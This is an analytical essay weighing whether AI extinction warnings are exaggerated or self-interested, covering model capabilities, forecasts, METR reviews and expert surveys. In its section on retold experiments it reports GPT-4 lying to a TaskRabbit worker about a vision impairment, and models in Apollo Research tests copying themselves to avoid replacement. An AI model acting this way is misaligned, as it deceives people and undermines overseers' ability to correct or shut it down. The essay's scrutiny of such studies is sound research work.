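One of the clearest abuses was a demonstration by Max Weiss, a Harvard student, who in October 2019 used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and volunteers did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

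OpenAI described GPT-2's abilities fairly accurately, but most of the harm it feared came years later, with better models. In May 2024, for instance, the company reported stopping five covert influence operations that used its systems. The staged release probably doesn't explain the delay, because little misuse came to light even after anyone could download the full model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

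On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a "large increase in capabilities". This time the fear was hacking. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Anthropic's tests, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic gave access to a consortium, Project Glasswing, so that the makers of important software could fix its flaws first.

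Kherroubi Garcia sees this as the GPT-2 strategy again, with Anthropic preparing the security industry for a threat that Anthropic itself will eventually unleash. Other critics made the more technical complaint that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. If a tool reports 5,000 flaws and 90 per cent of the reports are wrong, it has found 500 real flaws and engineers have to check 4,500 false reports. Anthropic had professional reviewers check 198 of the model's reports, and in 89 per cent of them the reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. This is encouraging about those 198, but it isn't a false-positive rate for everything the model flagged. Anthropic also couldn't publish the details of most flaws, because nobody had repaired them yet, so outsiders had to take the claim of "thousands"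 largely on trust.

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI for finding software flaws, raised a different objection. It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code where Mythos Preview had made its showcase discoveries, and several found the same flaws. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and finding it among millions of lines is much of the job.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

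More evidence came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

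The attack on HAWK is better evidence than the April announcement because other cryptographers could check it, and the people with most reason to dispute it conceded. It doesn't supply the missing false-positive rate, since breaking a signature scheme is a different task from searching software for flaws. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk. But together with the British test, it makes it hard to maintain that Anthropic made up the model's dangers for publicity. The announcement may still have been excellent publicity, which is relevant to the interest claim.

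### Who expected too much and who expected too little

Two cases could easily be unrepresentative, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18.

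Some of the forecasts Todd scored were his own, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Others concerned the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
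| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had predicted faster progress than most people on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, and many of his forecasts assumed a pace midway between the old one and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

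AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

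Todd has a stake in the result because critics had accused him of uncritically accepting AI executives' hype in his March 2025 article on the prospects for AGI. Most of the measures are also tests with definite answers, which companies can train their models to pass, so a model may improve much faster on them than at untidy office work. The revenue figures partly address this problem, since customers don't pay for test scores, although hype can influence customers too. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

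The scores are still evidence against the most common exaggeration claim, that people who talk up AI's abilities are overselling it. From early 2025 to late 2026, someone who discounted the whole field's forecasts as hype would have predicted progress less accurately than someone who believed them.

### Predictions that failed

Individual predictions by people who warn about AI, or sell it, have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent ones. By August it had settled five and marked four of them as misses:

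- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would do better than they did. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and there is a shortage.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025.
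- Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months.

The site counts only one success in five, but it selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the rashest, and relies on two language models to check its verdicts. It was also generous in counting the one success. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did, but Yudkowsky had thought it unlikely. In a disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano, he put the chance at a little over 16 per cent, while Christiano said 8.

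A missed prediction can also be either wrong or just early. Hinton was mistaken largely about what radiologists do. They do much more than read scans, and better software hasn't made them redundant. Amodei's forecast about code looks more like a mistake of timing. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, says the company's engineers were by then shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged between 2021 and 2025, and were mostly directing and reviewing the AI that wrote it. Anthropic is unusually keen to use its own product, so other firms probably lag behind it.

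It is too early to judge the gloomiest predictions about jobs. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Jones lists mass job losses among the alarms that have not come true, which is correct as of late 2026, but the five years end in 2030. A few companies have blamed AI for redundancies, but it would be just as premature to say this proves the prediction right.

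Sceptics' claims should be checked in the same way. In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by the end of that year. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast the coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts, but it came true in a little over a year.

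Marcus also made a much more accurate forecast for 2025 than Altman did. At the start of the year he predicted that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses. People who doubted Hinton's claim about radiologists were also right. The Ledger lists LeCun's later view, that human-level AI is at least a decade away, as pending.

Few people on either side correct their earlier claims. One exception is the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says this was probably true at the time but no longer is. AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament that August. De Neufville had by then started working with an AI forecasting company, and so had an interest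 in the new view, but anyone can look up the tournament's results.

Executives tend to be wrong about when something will happen, while sceptics more often say that a kind of system can't do something that it later does. A missed date can be a small error about the pace of progress, but when a system does what a sceptic said it couldn't, the sceptic's theory of how it works was usually wrong. An executive's prediction, however, may have helped raise money from people who believed it before the date passed.

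### Stories that lost their set-up

Some exaggeration comes from how people retell experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* traces one story to its source. On television in 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In Harari's version, GPT-4 failed and asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

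According to records kept by the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, its researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a false name, Mary Brown, and a credit card, and they dealt with the website on its behalf. When GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker knew how to solve captchas. Harari's version closely follows the account in GPT-4's "system card", the document in which OpenAI described the model and its risks. That account left out the prompts and the human help.

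GPT-4 produced the lie about bad eyesight itself. Quanta Magazine explains it as the most likely continuation of the text, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people who can't see them well. Even if that's right, the lie deceived the worker. The test showed that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when one would help with its task, but not that it would itself propose hiring someone or could do the job alone. The same system card reported, though people rarely repeat this on television, that early tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help.

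Hinton told a similar story in a lecture in July 2025. He said that researchers had told a chatbot they would replace it, then found that it had copied itself to another server. This showed, he said, that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". *Quanta* traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which checks models for deception. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy and to achieve its goal "at all cost", adding that "nothing else matters". They then let it find an email saying that it would be shut down because the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy. The email also explained how the model could copy itself. Hinton told *Quanta* that he had relied on a paragraph in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4.

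When asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton argued, as Bostrom does, that a machine has to survive to achieve its goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people don't behave like this. Someone you send for coffee doesn't start by accumulating resources and making sure nobody can stop them. Apollo's experiment partly supports Hinton, because a model with a strongly worded goal sometimes resisted replacement without anyone telling it to survive. But the wording was extreme, and when Apollo left out the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, deception became much rarer, though it did not disappear.

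The essay in *Quanta* concludes that such stories are "marketing copy". It shows convincingly that a company's document omitted the experiment's set-up, but it offers no evidence about why and calls its own explanation a guess. The essay was corrected on 14 April 2026 because it had misdescribed how the researchers guided GPT-4.

If researchers have to push a model hard to make it misbehave, the result is weak evidence about what it will do unprompted, but better evidence about what could happen if a careless or malicious user gives it similar instructions. Mitchell, who thinks fears of AI having a will to survive are mistaken, told *Quanta* that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

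### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Many extinction warnings depend on recursive self-improvement. Jones wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of it. Whether that is right depends on how much an AI must do by itself for the improvement to count as recursive.

If the term means AI that designs and builds its own successor without people, nobody has demonstrated it. Anthropic said in June that "we are not there yet" and that such AI is not inevitable. The same month, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, examined Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects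 lasting several weeks.

The warnings need only the weaker claim that AI is already making its developers faster. There was evidence for this when Jones wrote, though much of it was poor. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is a good example. Anthropic conceded that the number was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and not their quality. In July METR (2026) worked out what the increase might mean for a researcher's total output, using a standard formula from economics. If coding takes up a share β of a researcher's time, and AI multiplies the amount of code by M, total output grows by a factor of

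M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

when coding is half the job. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of the additional code were padding, so that the useful amount grew only about fourfold, the same formula would give a factor of about two.

Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, which works on preventing AI from escaping human control, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Here an organisation that warns about AI was objecting to an inflated claim about it. It had good reason to be suspicious, because in a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them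 19 per cent slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer tools do speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial no longer gives a dependable figure because many programmers now refuse to do the comparison tasks without AI.

The best evidence appeared four weeks after Jones's article. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let a small METR team examine its internal data and interview about 15 employees over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training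 did not explain it.

The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers. The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and METR thinks that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The earlier speed-up that Epoch AI found shows how other causes can speed up progress, because reasoning models came from a new training method and could have arrived without any help from AI.

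METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR took no payment, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is too close to the company. METR shares a building with some employees of AI laboratories and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. An auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

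These ties would be more worrying if METR had found what it expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Anthropic had also claimed less in public than its own figures suggested. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A company trying to make its AI look as powerful as possible would hardly have chosen the August wording. But Anthropic had a reason for caution, since its safety policy sets a threshold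 for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Jones is right that nobody has shown AI improving itself without people. But there is now decent evidence that AI speeds up AI research at one leading company. The size of the speedup is very uncertain.

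### From ability to extinction

Even if the companies have described their models' abilities accurately, it doesn't follow that AI is likely to kill everyone.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they judged that the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal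 report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

The review is awkward for both sides. Anyone who says that Anthropic's models were about to destroy humanity in July 2026 has to explain why a group that worries about this risk disagreed. But if the models were safe mainly because they were weak, the review becomes less reassuring as they improve, and METR's November assessment suggests they are improving faster. Something else would then have to keep the risk low, and METR was not convinced that Anthropic could show it had anything that would.

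Marcus (2026) attacks a later step in the argument. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* responds to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon said that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, and says they are not yet superintelligent, though they presumably will be eventually. Even if a machine had both the motive and the intelligence, he argues, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human. He has never seen anyone do this with any sophistication. He finds the account in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak, and says that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

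The usual reply to a demand for the exact plan is that you can know a chess program will beat you without knowing how. If you could predict its moves, you would play as well as it does. This is fair, but it assumes that the real world resembles chess, where the better player almost always wins. Intelligence counts for less where a plan needs factories, months of experiments or the cooperation of many people. Killing everyone is also much harder than winning a war, because eight billion people live in very different places, including some remote islands. So Marcus has a good case that extinction needs a separate argument.

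His case is weaker against other outcomes. Extinction warnings also cover a permanent loss of human control, which would not require a machine to hunt down the last survivors. Marcus's objection also does little to rule out a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. Jones, though he scorns the predictions, calls the existential threat "very real" and mentions rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure.

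There is no settled method for testing whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the science of loss-of-control risk from AI as "nascent" at best. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to pass those tests without making them trustworthy in other situations.

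The years without a disaster are also weak evidence. If AI becomes dangerous only above a level of ability it hasn't reached, both Marcus and Yudkowsky would expect those years to be uneventful. A long run of safe flights is reassuring about the next one because the aeroplane stays much the same, but the AI systems of 2028 will differ a great deal from those of 2026.

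## Surveys of experts with and without company ties

If people warn of extinction because they have a stake in an AI company, experts without a stake should worry less. Alexander says they worry just as much, and offers this as evidence against a corporate plot.

If experts with and without company ties were equally worried, that would count heavily against the idea that company money drives the warnings, since money can't explain the opinions of people who don't receive any. If company staff worried more, the result would be harder to interpret. Money could explain the difference, but it could also be that worried people are more likely to take such jobs, or that staff worry more because they see models before release. Neither result would show whether the warnings help the companies, because a professor's fear can impress investors too.

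### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, the project writes individually to every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading conferences or in a leading journal. It pays participants about $50, and in its 2023 invitation it said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress".

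AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, contains the newest results, which date from 2024. Alexander reports that most of the 1,580 were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

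The 2023 survey gives a better idea of how much such numbers depend on the question. It had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15 per cent, and randomly gave each of them one of three versions:

- One asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent.
- Another asked the same question about the next 100 years. The median was again 5 per cent.
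- The third asked only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median was 10 per cent.

The change of wording doubled the median, which makes the last answer inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers as a whole rather than in any individual's.

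The answers also varied widely between people. On the first version, the mean was 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), over three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The "over half" of 2024 could therefore reflect growing worry, or just the wording that produced the highest numbers the year before.

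Newspapers often shorten the result to a 5 per cent risk of extinction. AI Impacts concedes that this can mislead, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5 per cent. The critics can fairly call this exaggeration, though it comes mostly from people who repeat the survey.

AI Impacts also asked respondents about harms closer to the present, such as misinformation, inequality and help for authoritarian rulers. For each of eleven scenarios, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. While 68 per cent expected human-level AI to do more good than harm, nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Few of the researchers cared only about extinction or saw no danger at all.

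### Comparing people by employer

Alexander's figures for 2024 combine all the respondents, so they show that many academics are worried but not whether academics worry as much as company staff. AI Impacts checked the two groups separately in 2023 and found that both had medians of at least 5 per cent, so the worry is not confined to industry. But one group's median could still have been 5 per cent and the other's 10, and "industry" includes many firms that have never warned about extinction.

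*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that gives separate averages. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
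|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, which is the opposite of what the interest claim would predict. The gap is too small to mean much. Field's percentages for the different professions fit a total of 86 people, which would make 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. With the survey's overall standard deviation of 1.19, the gap between academics and industry, measured in standard errors, is

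(3.57 − 3.27) / √(1.19²/57 + 1.19²/14) = 0.85

Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors. The gap between academics and industry in Field's survey is smaller than that, so the results are compatible with no difference or a moderate one in either direction. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, even though the survey included so few safety researchers.

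Opinion outside the safety field was also less one-sided than either camp suggests. Overall, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The two figures total 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, though much of the public argument leaves out that possibility.

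The best evidence for the critics comes from interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some worked at universities and others at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

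The interest claim predicts this pattern, since investors would most like to hear about explosive growth. We would also expect it if company researchers had seen more than others. METR's later finding that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that they were right about the direction, though a doubling of pace is far short of explosive growth. The most common worries were concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view, neither of which is good publicity for the companies.

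A larger sample of experts may still include too few company employees to compare with other experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk for a study of both present harms and catastrophes, but only nine worked for a frontier AI company. A proper comparison would require asking the same questions of a few hundred people at the companies that give the warnings and a few hundred academics in the same specialities.

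Researchers' views on policy offer a less direct test. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People who were simply repeating a sales pitch would be unlikely to want that.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent its shutdown. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, thought we could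 always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the word "overstated" was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent (0.23 squared) of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Both sides had gaps in their knowledge, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

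The survey included an experiment that could have shown whether reading warnings about AI makes people more worried. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Worry rose a little afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *Wired* article.

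Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from knowing a literature. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that sceptical experts would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

### The reasons each side gives

Experts who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018. They split each argument into premises of five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Then they paired the optimists' arguments about extinction with the pessimists' and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

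About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over causes and 26 per cent were over forecasts, though claims about causes made up only 29 per cent of the premises and forecasts only 11 per cent. Present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the disagreements. Another 11 per cent of the disagreements were over values.

The pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent machine would pursue goals that have no place for humans. Ten optimists answered that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others said that AI would lack the drives that make animals dangerous, because people design AI, whereas evolution produced animals.

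The study compares one pair in detail. Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, that countermeasures have always followed new technology, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. The two agree about the current state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

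Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and someone with a financial motive would presumably offer respectable reasons too. One host also chose all the guests. But the study helps show that such a motive could have the most influence on forecasts, since a convenient forecast is much easier to keep up than a convenient belief about a present fact that anyone can check.

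Since leaving Meta, LeCun has run an AI company, worth $3 billion according to Alexander, so he still has a stake in his own forecast. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, are worried and don't work for AI companies. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Several prominent sceptics, including Emily Bender and Melanie Mitchell, have no AI company either. Among people without an obvious stake, opinion ranges from Yampolskiy's 99 per cent to outright dismissal.

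### Objections to the surveys

With a response rate of 15 per cent, the people who ignored AI Impacts could in principle overturn its result. Suppose half of those who answered put the risk at 5 per cent or more, but only a quarter of those who didn't answer would have. The share among all researchers would be

0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.29

and the true median would be below 5 per cent. Self-selection can distort answers far more than this. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question, the median was around 50 per cent.

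AI Impacts has a good reply. Most people couldn't have known from the invitation that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. More importantly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced that number. The opposite bias also exists, but it seems small. In 2024 twelve people used a link to explain why they declined, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". A few people who believe the distraction claim may therefore be missing from the results.

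But if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, expertise has little influence on the answer.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' complaint that framing survey questions around extinction promotes the idea. AI Impacts answers that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction. A more serious problem is that people handle small probabilities badly. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A cut of that size would turn 5 per cent into about one in 20 million, which is below even the very low limit Huw Price took from air travel.

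AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a person who means one in a million would naturally round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. The second point is persuasive about respondents who already had a number in mind, but less so about those who made one up on the spot, as many probably did.

AI researchers also don't have a good record as forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They have recently erred mostly by expecting too little from AI, but that doesn't show whether they also underestimate the chance of extinction.

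In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace calls the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage. This is the right way to use the surveys. To judge motives, we need to know whether people without a stake in the companies hold the belief, and it hardly matters whether researchers forecast well. Their forecasting skill matters a great deal for the exaggeration claim, though, and the surveys are weak evidence that the risk really is 5 or 10 per cent.

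Academics may also be less independent of the companies than their job titles suggest. Their students take jobs there, and their field gains prestige when AI seems important. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert called it "very problematic" that everyone assumes the AI laboratories have the best scientists and so must know what they are talking about. If professors defer to the laboratories, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

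There is some evidence that academics aren't simply deferring to company researchers. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 per cent among people who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia, and the academics in the interviews openly disagreed with company researchers about explosive growth. A shared interest in making AI seem important also doesn't explain why so many academics would warn of extinction when they could promise cures for cancer.

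Safety researchers also have a financial stake, because their grants depend on people believing in the danger. They were by far the most worried group in Field's survey, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also paid for the study. Grace has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. But at most about a tenth of the respondents to Grace's 2023 survey had a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines, and excluding them leaves the median estimate at 5 per cent. Safety grants could therefore help explain the most extreme estimates, but not the moderate worry of the majority.

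AI Impacts says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please anyone. But the money may be easy to find because funders like the results, so this isn't very reassuring. A better defence is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and methods, and that a peer-reviewed journal accepted both the 2016 and the 2023 surveys.

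## What the speakers said earlier, in private and at their own cost

Surveys show what groups of experts believe, but critics often accuse particular people, such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, of warning about extinction out of self-interest. If these people warn only to sell AI, we would expect them to have started when they had something to sell, to sound less worried in private, and to stop once the warnings cost them money. Evidence that they did otherwise suggests sincerity, but it is rarely conclusive. People can find a commercial use for a fear they already had, a private email to a donor can still be a sales pitch, and a resignation that costs someone money can also make them famous.

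### Before there was a company

Alexander says the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His earliest example is a conversation on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. MIRI's summary (2014) lists Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, as one of three guests from the effective altruism movement. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic after that.

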